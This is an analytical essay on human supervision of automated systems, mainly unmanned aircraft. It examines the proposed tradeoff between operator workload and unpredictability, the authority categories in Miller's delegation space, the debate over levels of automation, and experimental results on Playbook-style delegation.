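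Gaining experience also takes work, because the operator has to watch the machine, compare its choices with her expectations and remember the differences. If she spends 20 hours learning to predict the ten decisions and then saves 250 seconds on each mission, she needs 288 missions to recover the time. An experiment that starts after training leaves out this work, so its results may understate how much work delegation takes for people who use the system only occasionally.

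Work can also move from the mission to the planning before it. An aircraft that has to carry on when its radio link fails needs no work from its operator while the link is down, but the operator is less sure what it is doing. Designers often respond by giving the aircraft more autonomy, or by requiring more planning and authorisation before take-off. If researchers measure workload only during the flight, they may count work as saved when the operator did it beforehand.

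### When competency does not stay the same

Workload and unpredictability trade off at a given level of competency, but people who introduce automation often want to change what they achieve. Følstad and colleagues also studied a system to support crowd evacuation at places such as airports and stadiums. One participant said a venue trying to cut costs might have each member of staff monitor five times as many cameras. The staff might then be as busy as before, even though the automation saved work on each camera, so measuring only their workload would miss the saving.

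The triangle fits this case, since the staff cover more cameras with the same effort, but the case shows why an experiment has to fix the goal in advance. In another case study, researchers developing decision support for air traffic management hoped that automating small decisions would let controllers concentrate on larger tactical and strategic ones. If that happened, the controllers would be making different decisions towards broader goals, and comparing their workload before and after would reveal little about the tradeoff. The evidence comes from interviews and a workshop with four project representatives, so it doesn't show whether controllers' work changed as the developers hoped.

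A better machine can also change how much people delegate. When Gajos and colleagues made their adaptive interface more accurate, people used its adaptive features more. Better accuracy may therefore lead an operator to hand over more decisions, which raises her total uncertainty even if each decision is no harder to predict. Researchers who compare an old system with a new one, and let people use each as they like, will find it hard to separate the direct effect of better accuracy from the effect of delegating more.

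Følstad and colleagues report that Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers behind the four-stage model of automation, argues that the tradeoffs usually associated with automation may not be inevitable. They add that automating only the gathering and analysis of information typically improves routine performance without making performance worse when the automation fails. That finding concerns the tradeoff between routine performance and performance during failures, so it can't refute the claim about workload and unpredictability. It does suggest that which kinds of decisions a designer automates may matter as much as how many, but the invented mission treats all ten decisions alike.

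### Swarms

In a swarm, each robot follows fairly simple rules and responds to the others, and the group's behaviour emerges from many such interactions. This differs from delegation, in which subordinates carry out a play. Miller compared the two approaches in *Delegation Management Versus the Swarm: A Matchup with Two Winners*, a 2012 paper in *Human Control of Bioinspired Swarms*, a collection from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In doing so, he found a limitation in his own model.

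One difficulty with applying the triangle to a swarm is that the operator's uncertainty depends on what she needs to predict. If 50 robots each go left or right at random, an operator who wants to predict every robot's direction faces 50 bits of uncertainty. If she only needs to know how many go left, she faces fewer than 4 bits, because most outcomes are close to an even split. If she only needs at least 15 to go left, she can be more than 99% sure that they will. Adding robots gives the swarm more choices to make, but may leave her more certain about the result she cares about.

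This calculation assumes the robots choose independently, and robots in a real swarm usually don't. If each tends to follow its neighbours, a few early turns may send the whole group one way, so the even split is no longer likely. The operator may know the rule every robot follows and still be unable to predict what the group will do.

Taking decisions back may not help her either. In the invented mission, specifying one more decision removes one bit of uncertainty, but in a swarm, steering one robot may make the others react in ways she did not foresee. It is also hard to work out which individual behaviour will produce the group behaviour she wants, so more detailed instructions could increase her workload without making the swarm more predictable. The premise that people are more certain about their own decisions holds for the robot she steers, but not necessarily for the group.

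Researchers know little about how large these effects are in practice. *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on ‘Many-Agent’ Control Applications* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes human control of many agents as still understudied, especially in real-world research with 50 or more. It lists workload, divided attention and people's perception of emergent behaviour among the challenges. Conclusions about a handful of aircraft with separate tasks may not carry over to swarms.

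### Whether the claim can fail

Miller's allowance for better design makes the claim hard to test. If a new interface lowers workload and raises unpredictability, a defender can point to the tradeoff. If it lowers both, the defender can say that the design improved and the triangle became shorter, and if it raises both, that the design got worse. Because the claim fits every possible result, it gives a designer no reason to expect one result over another.

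A defender may also protect the claim by excluding bad arrangements. When monitoring takes 40 seconds, delegating all ten decisions is worse than delegating none on both workload and unpredictability, but perhaps no sensible operator would do it. The claim would then cover only arrangements that no other arrangement beats on both measures. Among these, less of one always means more of the other, but only because of how the defender selected them. Similarly, if a shopper crosses out every laptop that is both heavier and more expensive than some other laptop, the remaining ones will trade weight against price, even if nothing about making laptops requires that tradeoff.

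In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a similar concern about frameworks that rank automation by level. They ask why design guidance still depends on a model of "questionable predictive value", and whether the available data on human performance can support decisions about complex workplaces. Their paper is not about the triangle, but the same criticism applies if people use the triangle only to explain results they already have.

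The triangle can still be useful as a reminder. A designer who has halved the operator's workload should ask whether the operator now knows less about what the machine will do, and one who has made a machine fully predictable should ask how much reading that takes. An operator on duty also has to work with the existing design, so she still faces the choice even if a better design is possible. But these uses only require the tradeoff to be common, whereas Miller and Parasuraman claim that a given competency can be reached only by trading workload against unpredictability.

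A version that can fail has to hold the design constant and say what will happen when the operator delegates more:

*With the same software, interface, training and mission conditions, and with competency at a level fixed in advance, giving the automation more decisions lowers the operator's total workload and raises her uncertainty about what the automation will do.*

To test this, researchers could have the same trained operators fly comparable missions while delegating few, some or most of the decisions, with the order randomized. They would need to count the work of instructing, monitoring and checking, and ask the operators for predictions before they read the finished plan. They would also need to vary the machine's predictability without changing its accuracy, which the interface study by Gajos and colleagues suggests is possible, at least for simple tasks.

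The claim would fail for that system if delegating more reduced workload without increasing uncertainty, or if it increased both workload and uncertainty. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference they will treat as no difference. Otherwise, defenders of the claim can always dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the questionnaire was not sensitive enough.

Stated this way, the claim is probably true only of tasks where delegating a decision takes less work than making it and the operator can't already predict the outcome. It probably fails when she has to check everything and checking is slow, or when long practice has taught her what to expect. These conditions are more useful to a designer than a universal law because they can be measured before anything is built.

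Designers can also make claims about better design testable by committing to them in advance. Suppose they predict that a new alert will cut monitoring in the invented mission from 5 seconds to 2 for each delegated decision, without changing what the operator can predict. Delegating all ten decisions should then take 20 seconds instead of 50 and still leave 10 bits of unpredictability. If the operator instead takes 60 seconds because the alerts keep interrupting her, the prediction was wrong, even if the designers later redraw the triangle to fit the result.

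## How the detail of an instruction shifts the balance

An operator can delegate more decisions to software without changing her instruction. For example, she might give an unmanned aircraft the same instruction to photograph a bridge but stop asking to see the plan before take-off. She could also keep checking the plans but ask for a whole day's photography, or let the software use three aircraft instead of one. Each of these changes can save her work, but they leave her uncertain about different things.

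### The delegation space

Miller places such choices in a "delegation space" whose three dimensions are the levels of abstraction, authority and aggregation. Each act of delegation has four settings because authority is set twice, once for the task and once for the resources. The operator decides how large a task to hand over, how freely the automation may plan it, which resources it may use and how freely it may use them.

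Authority over resources is easy to overlook. In Miller's example, the automation may use an army company's own unmanned aircraft without asking, but needs permission to use the battalion's. The task and the automation's freedom to plan it are the same in both cases. The operator's extra work depends on how often the company's aircraft is unavailable. If she forgets the rule, she may also not understand why no aircraft has taken off.

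A larger task usually needs more equipment, but abstraction and aggregation can vary separately. For example, one aircraft can fly a whole mission, and a dozen can obey a single order to turn north. Miller counts an increase on any dimension as a higher level of automation, but gives no way to weigh an increase on one against a decrease on another. His scheme therefore can't rank an aircraft that plans entire missions but waits for approval against one that flies only to the next waypoint but acts without approval.

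### Seven categories of authority

Four of Miller's seven categories (approval, override, inform and full authority) determine much of a supervisor's checking work. The other three leave more of the task with the human. The second column of the table gives his definitions. The work and uncertainty in the last two columns follow from those definitions, and Miller did not measure either.

| Authority | What the automation may do | The operator's work | What she is unsure of |
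|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting | Giving the instruction | What it will do, and afterwards what it did |
| Inform | Plan and act, but it must report | Giving the instruction and reading reports | What it will do, until a report arrives |
| Override | Plan and act unless she steps in | Watching for a bad plan and stopping it in time | What it will do, and whether she can stop it in time |
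| Approval | Plan, then act once she approves | Reading every plan | What it will propose, and how it will fill in details missing from the plan |
| Recommend | Propose courses of action | Reading proposals, choosing one and deciding who carries it out | What it will propose |
| Monitor | Comment on what she plans and does | Planning, acting and dealing with the comments | When it will comment, and on what |
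| None | Nothing | The whole task | Nothing about the automation's part, since it has none |

Approval, override and inform roughly match levels 5, 6 and 7 of the ten-level scale. Recommend differs from approval mainly in who acts afterwards. The automation carries out a plan once the operator approves it, but after a recommendation she may do the job herself.

Workload falls unevenly from the bottom of the table to the top. An operator with a monitoring aid still makes the whole plan and also has to read the aid's comments, so she may work harder than she would without it. The aid saves work only if its comments catch mistakes that would have taken longer to fix.

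Override authority can also be more demanding than approval. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to read a plan. If the automation needed her approval, the aircraft would wait while she read. If it instead acts after 10 seconds unless she vetoes the plan, she has to judge a plan she has only half read. She could veto every plan as a precaution, which would bring back the work of approval, or let every plan through, which would leave her no better off than if the automation just informed her. Her workload therefore depends on how she uses her authority as well as on which category the designer chose.

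Miller suggests that "Report" might be a better name for "Inform", because a supervisor who can't change a decision may as well hear about it after the job is done. That is reasonable if she has only one aircraft to think about. If she has a second aircraft nearby, a report before the first one turns lets her move the second out of its way. The same report an hour later takes just as long to read but doesn't help her predict the turn.

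### "Overfly target" at three levels of detail

The level of abstraction determines how many of the decisions inside a task the operator makes herself. Miller illustrates this with a play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft with a suitable sensor flies within an acceptable distance of a target and takes images of it. In his simplified task tree, the play has four steps: "Achieve Airborne", "Fly to Target", "Photograph Target" and "Destage". Only "Fly to Target" divides further, into flights from one waypoint to the next.

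An operator can order the mission with one command, with a command for each step, or waypoint by waypoint. The table shows what each choice leaves to the automation.

| Instruction | What the operator specifies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| One command | The play and the target | The aircraft, how it gets into the air, its route and height, the timing of each step, how it takes the images, and how the mission ends |
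| A command for each step | The target, and when to start getting airborne, flying to the target, photographing it and finishing | The aircraft, the route, and the way the automation carries out each step |
| Waypoint by waypoint | Every waypoint on the route, as well as the commands for the other steps | The exact path between waypoints, the movements of the flight controls, and the details of the other steps |

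Even a simple step may have more than one method. To get an aircraft airborne, the planning software can have one take off or reassign one that is already flying. An operator who orders "Achieve Airborne" and expects a take-off in ten minutes may find that an aircraft is ready at once, because the software has taken it from another job.

For a hypothetical flight with eight waypoints, the three ways of giving the order take 1, 4 and 11 commands. The extra commands don't reduce the operator's uncertainty evenly. Going from one command to four lets her decide when each step begins but leaves the route just as uncertain, so the added commands don't help if she is worried about the route.

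She could learn more with a single restriction. Suppose she thinks the software is equally likely to take any of eight routes, which gives her three bits of uncertainty. Only two of the routes stay east of a river. If she orders "Overfly target" and adds "stay east of the river", she is left with one bit of uncertainty after giving two instructions instead of 11. The restriction works well only if she knows which feature of the route matters to her.

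Specifying every waypoint would remove the remaining doubt about the route, but it can lower competency. The planning software may have data on a headwind or fuel shortage that the operator has forgotten, and it has less room to adjust for them once she fixes the route. But if she knows about a danger missing from the software's map, her waypoints may be better than the software's.

The National Academies describe the same choice as "granularity of control", meaning how specific the human's input has to be. Their committee expects that systems needing less specific input will reduce the operator's work. It also warns that such systems queue up more tasks, so the operator may be less aware of the situation and less likely to notice when she needs to step in. The committee lists this as a topic for research. If the warning is right, someone who gives one command for a long mission may save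 time at the start but need that time later to find out what has gone wrong.

### Different authority within one play

An operator doesn't have to give the automation the same authority over every step of a play. Miller gives an example in which each step of "Overfly target" has a different kind:

1. "Achieve Airborne" has approval authority. The software proposes how to get an aircraft into the air and waits for the operator's consent.
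2. "Fly to Target" has full authority. The software flies a route of its choice and need not report anything.
3. "Photograph Target" has recommend authority. The software suggests how to take the pictures, and the operator decides what to do and who does it.
4. "Destage" has inform authority. The software carries out the final step and tells the operator what it did.

Miller offers this combination as a possibility and doesn't recommend it for any particular mission. It would suit an operator who cares which aircraft she sends and what it photographs, but not how it gets there.

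The combination also creates a problem that none of the steps has alone. Because the aircraft need not report during the flight, the operator may not know when it will reach the target, but it can't take pictures there without her decision. If she is busy when it arrives, it has to circle, using up fuel. She could avoid this with very little extra work by asking for one message five minutes before arrival. An operator choosing the level of authority for one step therefore has to consider what she will need to know for the next.

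Setting authority separately for every step would take time, so Miller proposes defaults. Some are based on feasibility. If nobody can inspect individual flight-control commands before the aircraft carries them out, the automation must have full or inform authority over them. Other defaults are based on policy. If the rules of engagement require a human to approve any weapons release, the automation can have at most approval authority for that step, even if the operator has delegated the rest of an attack with full authority.

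Playbook did not yet implement most of this. Miller wrote in 2005 that its early versions varied the level of abstraction and held authority largely constant. The software could develop any plan within the operator's constraints, then submitted it for approval before or while carrying it out. It was also assumed to be able to use any equipment within its reach. Researchers could use these versions to compare short instructions with detailed ones, but would have had to modify the software to test what happened when it no longer needed approval.

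If the automation submits a plan while already carrying it out, the operator can only interrupt it, which is closer to override than to approval as Miller defines them. Two studies of Playbook could therefore use equally short commands but demand quite different amounts of attention. Comparing their workload scores requires knowing whether operators saw the plan before or after execution began.

### Goals, plans, constraints and values

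Besides choosing how much detail to give, an operator chooses what the detail is about. Miller distinguishes five methods of delegation, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty:

- A goal is a state of the world to bring about, such as having a photograph of the bridge by noon. The subordinate may use any available means, and has to report if it can't succeed.
- A plan is a series of actions, such as taking off, following the river and photographing the bridge. The subordinate has to follow it if possible, whatever the outcome.
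- A negative constraint is an action or state to avoid, such as flying through a certain valley.
- A stipulation is an action or state to include, such as passing a particular staging point.
- A policy gives values to possible outcomes, and the subordinate tries to get the most value it can.

Miller holds that instruction by plans is more predictable than instruction by goals but more brittle, meaning that it works less well in unexpected conditions. For example, if low cloud covers the river, an aircraft that has to follow its plan flies along the river and photographs the cloud. An aircraft with only a goal may wait for the weather to clear or approach from another direction. It is more likely to return with a usable picture, but its operator can't easily predict when or from where it will take the picture.

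The plan is therefore a good choice when cloud is rare or a failed flight matters little. It also suits an operator who has to keep a second aircraft clear of the first, because a missing photograph may matter less to her than an unexpected turn. But the aircraft's behaviour is predictable only while it can follow the plan. If a closed runway prevents take-off, the operator gets a report that the plan has failed and has to make a new plan.

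Values are useful when a supervisor can't foresee which goals or plans will be appropriate. Miller and his colleagues built a system that let military commanders set priorities for a crowded communications network. A commander might give an importance of 0.2 to weather requests in general, but 0.8 to those that come from a reconnaissance task and ask for data from a particular satellite to be sent to a particular division. The software checks these rules from most specific to most general, and the first one that fits a request sets its importance. The software then allocates network capacity by importance.

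Such a policy saves the commander from judging each request, but whether a request is granted also depends on what else arrives at the same time. A request with an importance of 0.8 may be granted on a quiet morning but not during a battle. Other commanders' policies can also change the number. In Miller's illustration, one commander gives a request 0.9, his superior's value of 0.5 replaces it, and averaging that with the 0.7 from the commander above them both gives 0.6. Someone who knows only the first commander's policy would expect the request to get far better service than it does.

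Miller hypothesizes that the amount of detail in a supervisor's instructions follows a rough bell curve as her distance from the subordinate grows. A supervisor standing beside a subordinate gives little instruction because she can step in at any moment. With more distance she gives more, until she is so far away in space or time that she doubts whether she knows what to ask for, and then she leaves more to the subordinate. This fits the network commander, who has to write rules for requests that nobody has made yet.

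None of these systems offered all five methods. The airfield-attack prototype accepted plans and stipulations, and the policy system was separate software. Miller wrote that neither had yet been rigorously evaluated with human operators. His comparison of the methods therefore rests on their definitions and on experience of delegation between people, and it does not establish how much more predictable a plan is than a goal to a real operator.

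### Why detailed instructions can still surprise

Miller expects that more specific instructions will usually, but not always, bring a commander closer to the desired result. One reason is that a subordinate's behaviour also depends on what Miller calls the "backplane", the unstated rules, priorities and expectations the subordinate uses to interpret an instruction. For example, an unmanned aircraft's backplane includes its built-in return to a set point when it loses the control signal.

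A hypothetical flight shows how these defaults can defeat a detailed instruction. An operator wants to keep an aircraft out of sight of an enemy post, so she specifies eight waypoints along a deep valley. Between the fifth and sixth waypoints, the hills block the radio signal, so the aircraft climbs out of the valley and flies straight back to its set point, past the enemy post. The aircraft has worked as designed, but its behavior surprises the operator.

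If the operator had given a single command and asked for the aircraft to stay hidden, the planning software might have checked radio coverage and chosen another valley. Her more detailed instructions took more work and made the surprise more likely, because they sent the aircraft to a place where a default she had forgotten took over. The extra detail would have helped if she had remembered the default, or if the software had warned her that the route would break the radio link.

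Miller proposes that the software warn the supervising pilot before it begins a play that would bring an aircraft down to its minimum fuel. He also thinks the software should usually request confirmation of an instruction likely to destroy the aircraft, although a military supervisor may sometimes intend to destroy it. These checks show the operator part of the backplane when it matters, so she doesn't have to memorise it. They also interrupt her, and if most of the warnings concern risks she has already accepted, she may start dismissing them unread.

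An operator can't solve the problem by specifying everything. Miller observes that instructing in the most extreme detail becomes programming, which requires foreseeing every contingency and way of failing. He expects explicit instructions to interact with the backplane in unexpected ways in any system that is even moderately complex.

The operator can also gain understanding by spending time reviewing the finished plan. Miller considers this slower than giving detailed instructions, but it may be quicker on a long route. If each command takes 10 seconds, the 11 commands for the eight-waypoint flight take 110 seconds. Giving one command and spending 60 seconds reviewing the resulting plan takes 70. The operator also learns which aircraft the software has chosen, a detail she might not have thought to specify. But she will notice the danger of losing the signal only if the plan displays radio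 coverage, or if she knows the default and thinks of the danger herself.

A detailed instruction remains useful after the operator has given it, because the automation can report departures from it. If the operator has specified a route, the software can alert her when the aircraft leaves it, but if she has named only the target, a long detour breaks no instruction and the software may have no reason to report it. An approved plan can serve the same purpose if the software compares the flight with it and doesn't silently replace it whenever conditions change.

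### Two designs in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the helicopter aid that found places to hide and drafted contact reports, shows how different priorities can lead to different settings on the same machine. The crew delegated both tasks mainly by goal, with some constraints. The constraints on hiding places described what made a good location, while those on reports determined when the system could send one without the crew's approval.

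The search for cover was a small task, but the machine had a great deal of authority over it. The report was a somewhat larger task, because it included sending the finished message, but the machine normally had less authority over it. Ranking the two functions by the size of the task therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by how little the machine had to ask.

The consequences of a mistake help explain the difference. The pilots could ignore a poor hiding place after a glance, but a wrong report would be sent outside the helicopter and could mislead people who had no way to check it.

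The cover function still left some uncertainty. The system first worked out whether the pilots needed and wanted to react, and later whether the hiding places were important enough to display. An empty display could mean that there was nowhere to hide or that the system had prioritized something else. The pilots could not tell which without investigating, and they had little time for that during an attack. These descriptions don't compare the design with a version in which the pilots had to request or approve the search, so they show the reasons for the settings but not whether other settings would have worked worse.

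### The dispute over levels of automation

Miller's three dimensions are more detailed than the ten-level scale, but both give each task a setting. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who study human-robot teamwork, object that levels misdescribe interdependent work, in which what one partner can do depends on what the other is doing. The National Academies list Bradshaw and colleagues among critics who say that level schemes lack a scientific basis, focus on a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as substitutes.

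Following a truck through a crowded town illustrates the objection. The operator needs a steady picture to recognise the right truck, and the aircraft can keep its camera on the truck only after she has pointed it out. Giving the automation "approval" or "full" authority over "Follow truck" settles who may act, but a designer also needs to know what picture the operator needs, how she can point out the truck, and what happens when a bus blocks the camera's view. Johnson and colleagues propose "coactive design", which starts from these dependencies and uses them to decide what to automate.

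The example is a bigger problem for describing the whole system with a single number than for Miller's scheme, which could split the job into recognising, pointing and tracking. Even then, someone would have to add what each step needs from the others. Miller also limits his claim by describing delegation as a hierarchical relationship between a supervisor and subordinates, in contrast to a true network. The delegation space may be the wrong tool where two partners continually adjust to each other, as in following the truck.

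David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who drew up an influential set of levels together in 1999, have both defended the approach. According to the National Academies, they reply that levels:

- give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by setting out the ways to share control of a function
- offer a systematic way to study how automation affects workload, performance and awareness of the situation
- can change during use, so they don't imply a fixed division of labour
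- concern decisions that designers have to make in any case

The reply about change during use is convincing. Playbook's operators, for example, can give one command for one mission and a dozen for the next. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about interdependence. Even if the aircraft's authority over "Follow truck" changed every minute, a designer still wouldn't know from this what picture the operator needs.

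Kaber later moved some way towards the critics, accepting in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019) that levels are not the only factor in design. The paper proposes that designers use levels at the concept stage, to find feasible divisions of work and predict their effects, and coactive design at the detailed design stage and again when people test prototypes. For example, a designer might choose a level for "Follow truck" early on, and then find through coactive design that the operator needs a way to point. Endsley's newer model likewise treats the level of automation as one variable among several, along with the interface and how human and machine interact.

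This compromise depends on levels being useful for early predictions, which Jamieson and Skraaning doubt. They found that only four of the 18 experiments in a meta-analysis on degrees of automation had participants other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators to these four. The five studies yielded 15 correlations between the degree of automation and measures such as performance, workload and situation awareness, 12 of which were zero.

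Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether the differences between their results were statistically significant, so a small experiment could produce a zero even where a real effect existed. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Their table shows that researchers had little evidence that predictions from student experiments hold for experienced staff doing complex work, but it can't show that the degree of automation makes no difference to those staff.

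Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had first defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. The airlines gave this up because pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that have no single order. Their revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning report Kaber's defence that levels are handy and that researchers should not discard them before they have something better, but they reply that keeping a poor model may slow the search for a good one.

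Miller agrees with part of this criticism. In his reply to Kaber (abstract on ScienceGate's *continuous analog* page), he argues that any set of levels cuts a continuous space into blocks and treats everything within a block as alike. His counterexample is an e-mail filter that might delete some messages without notice, move others to a folder and leave the rest for the user. Giving the whole filter one level would hide most of what the user needs to know. He concludes that researchers need better models of how people and automation interact before they can draw up good levels.

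His seven categories of authority have the same weakness. An operator with 10 seconds to stop a plan and one with 10 minutes both have "override" authority, but the second has time to read the plan, ask a colleague and change her mind.

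## Whether delegating in plays reduces workload

Calling a play takes fewer commands than steering an aircraft, but giving commands is only part of a supervisor's work. If Miller and Parasuraman are right, an operator can delegate more of a mission and get the same or better results with less work overall. The results matter as much as the workload, because operators who report a low workload but photograph only half the targets may have done less of the job.

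The main experiments with plays let performance vary instead of fixing it in advance. Participants could therefore use any time a play saved to find more targets, so their workload might stay the same even if each target became easier to handle.

### Fewer steps to attack a target

Lisa Fern and Robert Shively tested plays in *A comparison of varying levels of automation on the supervisory control of multiple UASs* (2009), using a simulation of several unmanned aircraft. Operators attacked targets in one of three ways:

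- With "tools", the operator armed a laser, pointed it at the target, sent the coordinates to an aircraft carrying weapons, switched to that aircraft, armed a missile and fired.
- With "scripts", she started a script that handled the laser, then switched aircraft, armed the weapons and fired.
- With "plays", she selected "Prosecute Target" and fired.

With plays, participants in the simulation found and attacked targets faster, did a secondary task more accurately, and reported less workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) later cited this experiment and two others in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* as evidence that Playbook improves performance and reduces workload compared with manual control or with automation of one aircraft at a time.

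The 2009 result supports the claim, since workload fell while performance improved. The play took over arming a laser and switching between aircraft, which take time but little judgement, while the operator still decided what to attack and when to fire. She had no long plan to read afterwards, so the play shortened her instructions without adding much checking. But a play that plans routes for three aircraft would give her more to check and might save her less work.

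It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from delegation. A play leaves some choices to the automation, but a script can also save work by running a fixed series of steps. In this experiment the play took two steps and the script took four, so the benefit might have come only from the play being shorter. Comparing the play with a two-step script would show whether leaving choices to the automation saves any additional work.

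*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three earlier experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game in which a participant's robots try to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. Participants supervised up to eight robots with plays, with manual control by waypoints, or with both. They performed better with both, but their subjective workload rose slightly, perhaps because having more ways to give an instruction gave them more to think about. Since they also performed better, the results do not show that manual control would have achieved the same performance with less work.

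Demonstrations outside the laboratory are less informative about workload. At Fort Ord in California in April 2009, one operator used plays to direct a real unmanned helicopter, a real ground rover and two simulated aircraft. This proof of concept showed that one person could direct such a mixed group through plays. It did not show that plays reduced workload, because the same mission was not run without them.

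### More results for the same reported effort

Fern, Shively and colleagues ran a larger comparison, which NASA published in 2018, in which two operators shared a pool of aircraft. They recruited six pairs of friends or co-workers. All twelve were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown aircraft or served in the military.

Each pair watched two neighbouring areas in a simulator. One participant watched a building entrance in a dense city centre, and the other watched a road through the suburbs. They had four tasks, in order of priority:

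1. Attack any military vehicle that acquired a gun, after confirming it with a second aircraft's camera.
2. Track other military vehicles until they stopped.
3. Mark civilian vehicles as friendly.
4. Answer chat messages about the mission.

Both participants could see the pictures from every aircraft, but only one could control a given aircraft at a time. To take over an aircraft, a participant had to send a request and wait for the other to approve it.

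Every pair worked under three conditions. With manual control, they set waypoints and moved each camera themselves. With tools, they had aids for managing the cameras, such as on-screen lines showing where each camera pointed and a way to link several cameras to point at the same place. The "tools" of 2009 were closer to this experiment's manual control. With plays, they could order aircraft to watch a place, search along a road or prepare an attack, and either choose the aircraft or leave that to the software. The attack play locked the cameras on the target and put the laser and a weapon on standby, but the participant still had to activate the laser and fire.

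Participants did four eight-minute missions in each condition, covering both areas with three and with five aircraft. The main results were:

| Measure | Manual control | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
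| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| NASA-TLX | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |

The overall score gave most weight to the urgent tasks. For example, attacking an armed vehicle earned 50 points, and marking a civilian vehicle earned five. Plays and manual control both scored significantly higher than tools, but the 4.6-point difference between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between any of the conditions.

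#### Whether the questionnaire missed a saving

The workload ratings were also much the same whether the pair had three aircraft or five, although the share of civilian vehicles they marked rose from 55% with three to 68% with five. Perhaps the extra aircraft added no work because the participants could leave them watching places they would otherwise have had to search. Or the ratings may have been too coarse to pick up a real change.

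Based on a rough calculation, a large reduction in workload is unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected. The standard error of each average rating was about 2 points on the 100-point scale. If the errors for two conditions were independent, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 5.5 points either way. The same people rated both conditions, so the true margin may be smaller.

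Participants may also have worked as hard as they could with either interface. They were keen video game players, with a table of points beside them and only eight minutes to score. When plays saved them time, they could look for more vehicles instead of resting. Of the 30 civilian vehicles in each mission, they marked about 20 with plays and between 17 and 18 with manual control. They also attacked armed vehicles in the city in about half the time with plays. If so, plays made the work more efficient, but this improved participants' results instead of reducing their workload.

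Researchers could test this by asking pairs to reach a fixed score and no more, or by sending so few vehicles that everyone could mark them all. Participants would then have little to gain by working harder, so any time the plays saved would be more likely to lower their workload ratings.

#### What the less urgent tasks reveal

Fern and colleagues think plays may have freed some of the operators' attention, even though the questionnaire did not show it. They treat marking civilians as a secondary task that indicates spare capacity. Operators marked more civilians with plays, and answered chat messages about five seconds sooner than with manual control.

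The marking result is ambiguous because plays helped with that task directly. The surveillance play pointed cameras at the entrance where civilian vehicles appeared, so participants could have marked more of them without having more spare attention. A better secondary task would be one the plays can't help with, such as responding to a light beside the screen.

The chat results are mixed evidence on whether plays reduce workload. Participants replied faster with plays, but they answered only about 3.3 of the six messages in each mission, compared with 3.9 with manual control. Unanswered messages have no response time, so the average reply may have been faster partly because participants skipped messages when they were busy.

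Fern and colleagues suggest that manual control made people look around the whole screen more, so they noticed more messages, while plays and tools kept their attention on the camera pictures. If so, the missed messages are weak evidence of how hard people were working. Missing them would still matter in a real mission, where a message might contain a warning.

#### Why the tools did not help

The camera tools made performance worse without reducing participants' reported workload. Success at attacking armed vehicles, the most important task, fell from 56% with manual control to 32%. Fern and colleagues think that participants found it hard to tell when each tool would be useful. A play called "Prosecute Target" has an obvious use, but an operator with linked cameras has to work out when linking them will help, and that effort can cancel out the effort the tool saves.

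Fern and colleagues attribute much of the plays' benefit to how closely they suited the participants' tasks. They warn that a small set of plays is less likely to help in missions where the tasks keep changing.

The participants also had little training, with two practice missions on each interface before the scored ones. More practice might have helped them use the tools better and answer more messages while using plays. It might also have made manual control easier, so that plays saved less work. Professional operators could therefore gain more or less from plays than these participants did.

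### When the automation keeps asking for approval

A play may save an operator time whenever she gives an instruction, yet increase her workload if the aircraft need her more often. Researchers who estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise use two quantities to describe this. Service time is how long a vehicle needs the operator's attention, and neglect time is how long she can then leave it alone. If all the vehicles are alike, and she attends to one at a time, then:

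share of time busy = number of vehicles × service time ÷ (service time + neglect time)

Suppose an operator controls four aircraft, each of which needs 20 seconds of her attention and can then fly alone for 100 seconds. She is busy for 4 × 20 ÷ 120, or 67% of the time. If a play halves the attention each aircraft needs to 10 seconds, this falls to 4 × 10 ÷ 110, or 36%. But if she must also approve a change to each aircraft's plan after 30 seconds, she is busy for 4 × 10 ÷ 40, or 100% of the time, which is more than with the longer instructions and fewer interruptions.

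*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports a similar problem in an MIT simulation of air, sea and land vehicles. Operators approved lists of tasks, while the vehicles worked out among themselves which would do each task. The operators delegated by goals rather than plays, but the same question arises about how much checking the operator has to do.

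The planning software could produce a new schedule within seconds. When it rated a new schedule as better than the current one, a button turned green and a sound prompted the operator to compare the two. She could accept the new schedule, reject it or try to change it. The researchers limited these prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, so a 15-minute mission could have up to 30, 20 or 7 prompts.

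When the software prompted operators to check plans more often, their workload rose, and both their performance and the whole system's got worse. About 35% of participants reported frustration with the planner. The amount of delegation was the same in every condition, because the vehicles always had the same freedom to act and carried on with the last approved plan between prompts. The level of delegation therefore can't predict workload by itself, even if the designer has specified exactly which decisions the automation makes.

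Leaving out the prompts would not fully solve the problem. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes planning software as "brittle" because it considers only the factors that its designers thought important and could quantify. An operator who knows that a target has become urgent or that a camera image looks suspicious can correct the plan, but doing so takes work.

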